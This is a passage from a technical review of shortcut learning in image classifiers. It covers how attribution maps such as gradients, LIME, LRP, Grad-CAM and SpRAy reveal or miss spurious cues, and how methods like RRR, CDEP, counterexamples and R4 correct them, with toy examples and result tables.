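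With pasted images, researchers can run a more precise test by replacing only the background or only the object and counting how many answers change. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that an ordinary network trained on UrbanCars changed 22.9% of its answers when the background changed and 18.0% when the object did. A model that merely leaned towards "truck" would give the same answer before and after the change. Sarridis and colleagues don't report this test for their 194 models, although it would show how many of the errors come from the cues.

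Their study also leaves out proprietary models and anything above 3.6 billion parameters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied GPT-4o, a proprietary model that answers questions about images. The researchers collected its errors on existing benchmarks and identified those that seemed to come from a spurious correlation. For each of these errors, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, to check whether removing the cue helped. Because they started from errors, the collection can't show how often GPT-4o used shortcuts, or whether it did so less than smaller models.

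## How explanations are used to find a shortcut

Using larger models or filtering the data does not reliably remove shortcuts, so someone has to look for them in the trained model, usually with an attribution map. Several methods produce these maps, and their maps can conflict for the same model.

### Four ways to compute an attribution map

Input gradients measure how much a class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. If f(x) is the score that the model gives a class for image x, the importance of pixel i is

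G(i) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Suppose a model computes a score for "game" from three pixels, one showing a player and two showing grass. Each pixel has a value from 0 (nothing there) to 1. The score is player + 3 × min(left grass + right grass, 1), so grass counts three times as much as the player until the two grass values add up to 1. Beyond that, more grass doesn't raise the score.

| Image | Player | Left grass | Right grass | Score | Input gradients (player, left, right) |
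|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a pitch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| A whole pitch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the first image, the gradients show that the score is more sensitive to the grass than to the player. In the second, the grass is past the limit, so a slight change to either patch of grass has no effect and both gradients are zero. The map would highlight only the player, although erasing the grass would cut the score from 3.5 to 0.5.

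LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in their paper on wolves and huskies, makes larger changes. It divides the image into patches, creates many copies with some patches hidden, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which patches are visible, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its importance. In the whole-pitch example, each of the three pixels is a patch, so there are eight ways to hide or show them. If all eight copies had equal weight, LIME would give the player an importance of 0.5 and each grass patch 1.5.

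Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's share of the score, called relevance, among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the rule as

R(i) = Σⱼ [ z(i, j) / Σₖ z(k, j) ] × R(j)

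where R(j) is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer and z(i, j) is what neuron i contributed to it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's score. For the whole pitch, grass contributed 3 of the 3.5 points, and LRP would split them equally between the two patches, which matches LIME's result.

Grad-CAM, published by Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, is designed for convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid, which gives one weight per pattern. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the image. In a typical network that takes images 224 pixels wide, the last grids have 7 × 7 cells. Each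 cell therefore covers a square 32 pixels wide, so a small logo can blur into whatever is next to it.

Different explanation methods can give different results for the same network. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a square that indicated the correct label, then measured how much each type of explanation focused on the wrong region. The same uncorrected networks scored 23% with input gradients, 39% with Grad-CAM and 60% with LIME.

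### Explaining why two images look similar to a model

All four methods explain the score for one class, but many developers use CLIP only for its image vectors. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, explains why two images have similar vectors, without needing a class or a classifier.

The similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first of which responds to print and the second to trucks, and two photographs of garbage trucks both have the vector (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, of which 0.64 comes from print. BiLRP traces these amounts back to the images. It runs LRP on each number in each vector and computes

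R(i, j) = Σₘ Rₘ(i) × R′ₘ(j)

where Rₘ(i) is the relevance of region i in the first image to the m-th number, and R′ₘ(j) is the same for region j in the second. A large value means that the two regions together make the images similar to the model. In the example, the pair formed by the two logos would receive 0.64. Researchers usually draw the result as lines between the images.

This is how Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 X-rays by their printed annotations. They didn't need to know which hospital or collection the images came from. But someone still has to choose which pairs to examine, and 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs. Earlier research had already found ordinary classifiers relying on the logo on the garbage trucks, so that discovery wasn't entirely new.

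### Sorting thousands of maps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue borders in aeroplane pictures using a program called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which works in four steps.

1. Compute an attribution map h for every image, either over the pixels or over the neurons of an inner layer.
2. Link each map to the maps most like it. One measure of the similarity of maps i and j is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
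3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each image a few coordinates, so that images with similar maps end up close together.
4. Plot or cluster the images. A person then looks at each cluster and decides what its members have in common.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear clusters, one for zeros that the network recognizes by colour and one for those it recognizes by shape.

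They also measured how well SpRAy could label images by a known cue, since many correction methods need such labels. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, with as few as ten in the smallest groups. The table gives the share of images in each of SpRAy's groups that were correctly assigned.

| Task | Shortcut cue | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 99.8%, 100% | 82%, 100% |
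| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 99.1%, 99.4% | 20%, 58% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast that differs by hospital | 65%, 71%, 99.8% | 82% |
| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 87%, 97% | 63%, 76% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

The labels for background brightness were nearly perfect. The 82% in that row means that nine of 11 images were in the right group. For the watermark, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, including six of the ten that belonged there and 24 that didn't. Labels this inaccurate are a poor basis for correcting a model, but the cluster might still give a person a useful hint, because bold watermarks made up 20% of it and only 2% of all unsmiling faces.

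Gender may have been difficult for SpRAy to detect because no single region of a face shows it. The face network also depended less on gender than the square-sorting network did on background brightness (their average group accuracies were 72.7% and 51.1%), so there was less of a separate strategy to find.

Even the good results depended on knowing the cue in advance. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images in many ways and drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have reproduced some of these clusters. The best choice of layer also varied from one dataset to another.

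SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature other than the one being studied. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and SpRAy separated these from the rest instead of sorting by colour cast. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. SpRAy isn't told which cue the researcher is looking for, so the clusters follow whatever differences between the maps stand out most. A black bar stands out more than a slight tint, and ten images may vary too much among themselves to form a cluster.

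In small datasets, such features can also correlate with a label by chance. All the images with the bar happened to show healthy tissue, so the network may really have learned to use it. Finding this would be a success for someone looking for unsuspected shortcuts. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour and didn't test whether the networks relied on them.

### When the map misses the cue

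Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted it as a shortcut model if its prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as a normal model if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then applied four gradient-based attribution methods, a method that ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that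 the user chooses and illustrates with example images.

The maps generally marked the tag or the stripes in images that contained them. Neither the maps nor TCAV reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. Ranking the training images worked better. For a blurred test image, more of the top-ranked training images were blurred if the model had learned the shortcut than if it had not.

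A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. If a map highlights the background, the model could be using the scenery, the blur, the colours or the traces of JPEG compression. The toy example has a different problem, because the gradient there is zero and the grass doesn't show up at all. LRP or LIME would make the grass show up, but neither would show whether the model was using the grass or the blur.

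One remedy is to explain the prediction using something other than pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for D2Neighbors, the defect detector that relied on image noise. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, but they also showed some unexplained importance in the background. The researchers added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back again, which leaves the predictions unchanged but lets LRP score each frequency. Most of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, which represent fine-grained detail. This prompted their test with smoother images. The method works only if someone chooses a representation in which the cue is visible, and frequencies won't help with every cue.

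### When the map highlights something the model doesn't need

Adebayo and colleagues also checked for false alarms by explaining normal models' predictions on images with a tag. They compared maps using a similarity index and considered 0.2–0.4 weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. These are the results for input gradients.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
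| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut model and normal model on an image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

For dogs, the normal models' maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the shortcut models' maps. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms.

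A tag may stand out on a map simply because it has high contrast and sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The table gives the networks' AUC for telling dogs from cats, as a percentage.

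| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the first kind of network had learned the shortcut, as its drop from 92.3 to 79.0 shows, but the maps looked much the same for all three. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and two versions of LRP. With each method, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance, but about average importance when the researchers removed the watermark.

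The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2–3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones, and repeated the experiment. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well. But with one version of LRP and another method, Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area. Both methods in effect multiply gradients by pixel values, which would explain why bright areas lost importance when their numbers became small.

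Some of the maps may still have been correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images but 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so an unfamiliar watermark did affect their answers. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the networks that had seen watermarks equally often on cats and dogs may have used them to infer what was underneath. In both cases the watermark can affect the calculation without being a shortcut. The researchers also discarded the sign of each importance score, which separates evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". Maps that kept the sign might have distinguished the networks better. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and didn't test plain input gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME.

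Still, a person usually has one model and its maps, with no shortcut-free model for comparison. To find out whether a highlighted feature is a shortcut cue, they need to add or remove it and see whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues' check did this, and it clearly separated models whose maps looked alike. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise followed up their BiLRP results by adding the logo to truck pictures. An attribution map can help a person choose which features to test, even if it produces many false alarms. It can't help with a feature that the person doesn't notice in the map.

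### When people don't recognize the cue

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

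| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, normal model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient maps averaged over noisy copies | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations helped participants detect a shortcut without a warning, and that only TCAV helped those who were warned. The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw gradient maps or TCAV scores rated the shortcut model a point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and most developers would want a lower one for a model that identifies dogs by a planted tag. One-point differences may also be partly due to chance, since warned participants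 who saw no explanation preferred the shortcut model.

The shortcut is harder to notice if none of the displayed images contains the cue, because the only sign would be something else odd in the model's maps. The last row of the similarity table, with values of 0.32 to 0.42, suggests that the two kinds of model produce different maps for untagged images. However, two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much.

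In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used images of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones, all from different starting points. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it hadn't seen. The classifier was right 71–89% of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps of images that lacked the cue but belonged to the class associated with it, the classifier was right 84–90% of the time.

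Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people often can't see. This result doesn't give developers a detector for unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers already knew. Half of those models were trained on the cue the classifier had to detect. A practical detector would also have to work on photographs, which vary far more than simple shapes.

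SpRAy is a more practical way to help people notice a cue, since a cluster of similar heat maps is easier to spot than one odd map among thousands. The blue borders are the best example, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed them when looking at the heat maps earlier. A person still has to recognize what the images in a cluster have in common, which would be hard if it were a faint compression trace. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SpRAy, and Delzer and Bender knew which cues they were looking for, so neither study measured how often people can find an unsuspected shortcut this way.

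## Correcting a model by marking what it should ignore

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier recognized horses by a line of source text in the images, but they offered no way to correct the classifier. One remedy is to mark where the text appears in the training images and train the model to ignore those regions. A **feedback mask** is a person's marking of the regions a model should ignore or use.

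In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) built such corrections into a general procedure they named **explanatory interactive learning**. A person corrects the model's explanations as well as its answers, and the model trains again on both kinds of correction.

### The correction loop

Friedrich and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. It starts with a model trained on annotated images, plus a pool of images that still lack a label, a corrected explanation, or both.

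1. **Select.** Take images from the pool, either at random, by hand, or by a rule such as how uncertain the model is about them.
2. **Explain.** Have the model predict a label, and compute an attribution map for the prediction.
3. **Obtain feedback.** Show a person the image, the prediction and the map. The person corrects the label if necessary and marks what is wrong with the explanation.
4. **Revise.** Move the image and its feedback to the annotated set and train the model again.

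The loop ends when the budget for feedback runs out or the model is good enough.

Teso and Kersting describe three cases at the feedback step. If the prediction and explanation are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and need not correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that the map should not have highlighted. All 980 of the pitch reader's correct answers would fall under the third case.

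The rule for choosing which images people check matters more for shortcuts than for ordinary errors. In active learning, the older method that Teso and Kersting extended, people usually label the images the model is least certain about. But a model that relies only on the pitch is equally confident about every image, including those it gets wrong, so its uncertainty doesn't show which images to check. Friedrich and colleagues select images at random in their experiments, which is enough to find a common cue but could take a long time to find a rare one.

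### From a mask to a penalty

Most methods carry out the last step by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_pred + λ × L_exp

L_pred is the usual prediction error, and L_exp, the explanation error, measures how far the model's explanations depart from the person's feedback. The number λ sets the weight of the explanation error.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, supplied the explanation error that most later methods modify. Their method, RRR, aims for a model whose output stays the same when a marked pixel changes, which means that the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel should be zero. Squaring the derivatives keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Adding them up over all images n and pixels d gives

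L_exp = Σₙ Σ_d [ M(n, d) × ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log p(n, k) ]²

where M(n, d) is 1 if the person marked the pixel and 0 if not, and p(n, k) is the probability that the model gives to class k. Ross and colleagues used the logarithms of the probabilities because this worked best in practice. Images without a mask add nothing to the term, so a developer can mark some images and leave the rest alone.

Choosing λ is difficult because developers normally pick such a setting by checking accuracy on held-out data, which would favour a model that uses the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two terms are of similar size, and report that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ is far too large, the model stops learning the labels and does no better than guessing. Friedrich and colleagues instead chose the values that gave the best accuracy on test images where the cue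 no longer indicated the label, which is possible only if someone has already noticed the cue.

### What the other methods change

| Method | Explanation | What the person marks | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradients | Regions to ignore | Penalty |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Regions to ignore | Penalty |
| RBR | Influence functions | Regions to ignore | Penalty |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Regions to ignore | Penalty |
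| HINT | Grad-CAM | Regions to use | Reward |
| CE | Any method | Regions to ignore | Altered copies of images |

**RRR-G**, from *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), moves the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. The network has already combined pixels into larger patterns there, so the penalty acts on those patterns, but only at the resolution of Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Schramowski and colleagues tried it on five classes of PASCAL VOC and marked the source text on the horse pictures. In their examples, the corrected network's heat maps no longer highlight the text. Test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. This may be because the test pictures carry the same text and the network has stopped using it, but a penalty that damaged useful features would also lower accuracy.

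**RBR** (Right for the Better Reasons), which Shao and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies the input gradient at each pixel by an influence function, a second-order derivative that measures how altering that pixel in a training image would change the trained model. The penalty is the sum of the squared products over the marked pixels. Second-order derivatives take a lot of computation, and in experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, training with RBR took up to 13 times as long as ordinary training.

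**CDEP** (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) does without gradients of the input. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, pass the image through the network once and split the result at each layer into two parts, so that at the end

score = β + γ

where β is the contribution of the marked region and γ is everything else. The explanation error is the distance between β and a target, which is zero for a region the model should ignore. A target can also apply to pixels taken one at a time. For digits whose colour gives away the label, Rieger and colleagues set the contribution of every single pixel to zero, so that the network could use only combinations of pixels, such as strokes.

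Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than recent gradient-based methods, because those methods must compute the gradient of a gradient. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP was only slightly faster than RRR, a gradient-based method, on a small network. Training took 451 seconds with CDEP, 492 with RRR and 96 with no correction.

**HINT** (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2019, rewards the model for using the right region. Friedrich and colleagues tested a version in which the mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the explanation error is the mean squared difference between this mask and the Grad-CAM map. They say HINT doesn't train a model to avoid the cue, but the formula as written also penalizes importance outside the object, because the mask is 0 there.

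**CE** (counterexamples) changes the training data, not the loss. Teso and Kersting copy the image, keep its label, and alter only the marked part, which they fill with random values, some other value, or the same part of another image from the same class. They justify this with a linear classifier. If two copies differ only in the marked part and both lie on the classifier's margin, they must get the same score, so the weighted sum of their differences must be zero. CE works with any model and any explanation method. However, filling the marked part from another image of the same class looks risky when nearly all images of that class carry the cue, because the copied part will usually contain it too.

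### What the penalty does to the two-feature model

In the two-feature model from the section on training, the score is a × (intended feature) + b × (cue). The derivative of the score with respect to the cue is b for every image. A penalty on this derivative, averaged over the images, is therefore simply λb². (The original RRR formula uses log-probabilities and gives λb²(1 − 2p)², where p is the predicted probability of "game". This is almost the same when the model is confident, but it vanishes when the model is undecided.)

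The penalty subtracts 2λb from the push on the cue's weight. It doesn't change the formula for the push on the intended feature's weight, but that push depends on how much error remains, and a smaller cue weight leaves more error. In this table, the intended feature's weight is fixed at zero in the two middle columns, while in the last column both weights are trained from zero in steps of size 1.

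| λ | Where the cue's weight settles | Push on the intended feature's weight | Steps until the exceptions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | 0.008 | about 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.051 | about 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.082 | about 22 |

Without a penalty, the cue eventually removes 92% of the intended feature's initial push, but with λ at 0.5 it removes only 18%. With further training, the cue's weight shrinks towards zero instead of settling near 1.95.

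The penalty makes an even bigger difference if a larger network has memorized the exceptions, because it works without any remaining images that contradict the cue. With λ at 0.5, the push on the intended feature is still 0.079, and the model learns to classify new exceptions correctly about as quickly as before.

Altered copies have a similar effect. If every image gets one copy in which the cue is random, the cue agrees with the label in 74% of the enlarged dataset instead of 98%. Three copies lower this to 62% and five to 58%. The cue's weight settles at 1.05, 0.49 and 0.32 respectively, so most of the benefit comes from the first copy. Teso and Kersting saw the same pattern on pictures of clothing with a telltale square in one corner, where accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per image and to 85% with three or five.

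### Marking one cue when there are two

Now suppose the model receives the pitch as two inputs, grass and white lines, which always have the same value. A person sees the grass highlighted and marks it, but does not mark the lines. The score is now a × (intended feature) + b × (grass) + c × (lines), and the penalty is still λb².

The prediction error depends only on the sum b + c, so the model can reduce the penalty to zero without losing accuracy by moving all the weight from the grass to the lines. The table shows this for λ = 0.5, with the intended feature's weight held at zero.

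| Training steps | Weight of grass (marked) | Weight of lines (unmarked) | Push on the intended feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.99 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 3.73 | 0.008 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 3.89 | 0.008 |

The lines end up with exactly the weight that the single cue had before the correction, and training strengthens the intended feature as little as it did then. But the grass has a gradient of zero, so someone who checked only the marked region would conclude that the correction had worked. CE fails in the same way if the copies alter the grass and leave the lines unchanged.

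Ross and colleagues produced this kind of switch on purpose. They made 5 × 5 pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalized gradients in the corners, the networks learned the top-row rule instead, and 50 marked images (0.2% of the dataset) were enough if every training batch included marked examples. Either rule classified the images correctly, so the switch did no harm.

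They also used this behaviour to search for alternative models without any masks. They trained a network, automatically marked the pixels with the largest gradients, trained another network to ignore those pixels, and repeated the process. On images of digits with a grey square that indicated the label, the second network no longer relied on the square. Some later networks did so again, though, and a person still has to decide which of the resulting models is right for good reasons.

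With photographs, nobody knows in advance how many cues there are. After Friedrich and colleagues penalized the coloured patches in a set of skin images, they noticed in the corrected model's maps a cue they hadn't known about, the dark corners of some pictures. It's unclear whether the correction increased the model's reliance on the corners or only made that reliance easier to see. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, acknowledge the general problem, citing Li and colleagues' work on multiple shortcuts, but regard it mainly as a failure to find and mark all the cues. That fairly describes the method's job, but finding all the cues is the hard part with uncurated data.

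Masking only part of a single cue seems to do less harm than the example suggests. Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR worked nearly as well when the mask covered only half of the grey square. This may be because their network was convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so it can't easily learn to ignore grey in one half of a square while using it in the other. But it can treat grass and lines separately because they look different.

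### When a small gradient hides a large effect

A zero gradient means that the input has no effect in a linear model, but in a deep network it means only that a tiny change to this particular image has no effect, as with the grass in the earlier example of a whole pitch.

A penalty on gradients can make matters worse, because training may flatten the function at the training images while the model still relies on the cue. Suppose the cue is always 1 or −1. A linear model with a weight of 3 adds 3 or −3 to the score, and the squared gradient is 9. A more flexible model could instead add 3 × tanh(5 × cue), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This adds almost exactly the same amount to the score, but the curve is nearly flat when the cue is 1 or −1. The gradient there is about 0.003 and its square about 0.000007, so the penalty nearly vanishes while every prediction stays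 the same.

Ghitu and colleagues tried to measure how far gradients at the training images can be trusted. They computed upper and lower bounds on the gradients in the masked region under slight changes to that region, then averaged the gap between them. For skin images with an added coloured patch, the gap was 6,742 after ordinary training and still 5,763 after training with RRR. These are worst-case bounds and may be far wider than the real variation, but they show that RRR gave almost no guarantee about the gradient away from the training images.

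### Penalizing the worst gradient nearby

The repair that Ghitu and colleagues propose is to penalize the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each image. They call it R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For an image x with mask m, the explanation error is

L_exp = max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here ξ is a change to the image, ε is the largest size allowed, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only the marked region changes and only its gradients count. In the tanh example, a neighbourhood of ε = 1 around a cue value of 1 reaches down to zero, where the gradient is 15, so the trick no longer works. With ε = 0.1, the largest gradient is still only 0.007. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to include the steep part of the curve.

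If the gradient in the marked region is at most δ throughout the neighbourhood, any change of size ε within that region can alter the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, δε(1 + ε/2), by assuming that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative. That assumption is not true in general, and the limit δε doesn't need it.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a realistic network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes to the marked region and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 uses gradients to search step by step for a bad change. Both can miss the maximum and so underestimate it. Cert-R4 computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible gradient, but this overestimates the maximum. The printed formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x rather than its size. Such a term alone would be zero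 for a linear model that relied entirely on the cue, so the actual training presumably also penalizes the gradient at x.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first three datasets have planted cues (a grey or coloured patch in a corner, or a name added to a film review), while the other two have cues that were already in the images.

| Dataset | No correction | RRR | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
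|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a grey patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with an added patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with an added name | 0.1 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Skin cancer, coloured patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Diseased leaves, background | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues report about 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods, or six points of accuracy on average. At least one version of R4 clearly beats RRR on every dataset, but it isn't always the same version, and someone without a suitable test set wouldn't know which to choose. The results also vary widely between training runs. On the leaf dataset, the standard deviation was 21 points for RRR and 29 for Rand-R4.

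Cert-R4 gives the strongest guarantee, but it may be the hardest to use on large models. Its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers changed the size of the network, and its bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks. The researchers report no Cert-R4 results for the study's two pretrained models, BERT and the image network ResNet-18.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about what earlier tests of RRR had measured. On the digits, the accuracy of RRR and several other methods barely changed with the share of training images that had masks. It depended much more on weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of all the network's weights. One explanation is that smaller weights make the network's function less sharply curved, so the gradient at a training image is a better guide to how the function behaves near that image. But weight decay can't replace marking the cue,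 because it doesn't distinguish the cue from the intended feature. In the two-feature model, it would favour the cue, since the faint intended feature needs five times the weight, and so 25 times the penalty, to have the same effect on the score.

### Marking the wrong region or the right one

Five of the six methods rely on marking what the model should ignore, partly because that is easier than marking what it should use. Anyone can see that a line of source text isn't part of a horse. Marking the right reason means outlining the horse in every picture and deciding whether the rider and the saddle count. Sometimes even an expert can't do it. Schramowski and colleagues, who worked with leaves infected by a fungus, point out that nobody can be sure what a valid explanation would look like in the early stages of the disease. Wrong reasons are also easier to mark automatically. Rieger and colleagues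 located the coloured patches in skin images with a program that looked for areas unlike skin.

Penalties also have a mathematical advantage, because the gradient for an irrelevant pixel should be zero. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in relevant regions but decided against it, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when the model is confident.

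A penalty, however, doesn't limit how the model uses the unmarked parts of the image, as the example of the grass and the lines shows. A reward alone makes the model use the intended feature but doesn't stop it from relying on the cue. If a reward in the two-feature model is strong enough to fix the intended feature's weight at 1, the cue's weight falls only from 3.89 to 3.70, and the model still gets every exception wrong. An attribution map would correctly show that the model uses the players, but the pitch would still determine the answer. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of feedback, which partly addresses both problems. In the example with two cues, fixing the intended feature's weight at 1 and penalizing the grass would still allow the lines to determine the answer.

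Both kinds also require the cue to occupy its own region of the image. When Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 with faulty masks, oversized masks did the most harm because they also suppressed the intended feature, and undersized masks did little. Compression traces and blur can cover an entire photograph, so a mask over them would also cover the players.

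## How well marked corrections work in tests

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of this kind, testing all six methods on the same data. They used two sets of small images with a planted cue and one set of medical photographs with a naturally occurring cue.

The tests used two image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of ten types of clothing, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image had a planted cue, a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner. The square's shade indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images, so a network that relied on it would often misclassify them. Every training image had a mask, which covered the digit or garment for HINT and the square for the other methods. The researchers trained a small convolutional network five times with each method. They also trained it on images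 without squares to see how accurate it could be with no cue to learn.

| Training | Digits, test accuracy | Clothing, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| CE | 98.9% | 87.7% |

RRR did as well on both sets as training without squares. The digits were an easy test, because even the uncorrected network got 78.9% right, while a network that relied only on the square would have scored about 10%. The methods differed more on the clothing images, where RRR-G and CDEP recovered only 60–66% of the lost accuracy. Their accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.5% to about 90%. Their penalties probably interfered with learning to recognize the clothes.

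HINT didn't help at all on clothing when its masks covered the whole relevant region, but it raised accuracy by 21 points when they covered only half. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the full masks failed because rewarding the right region is too weak a correction. That fits the two-feature model, where a reward left the cue's weight almost unchanged. But if weak rewards were the only problem, half a mask shouldn't work better than a whole one, so something else may have gone wrong in the run with full masks.

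### The wrong-reason score

Because test accuracy reveals a shortcut only on a suitable test set, Friedrich and colleagues proposed a second measure, the wrong-reason score. It is the share of the cue's area that an attribution map highlights:

WR = Σ_d [ b(d) × M(d) ] / Σ_d M(d)

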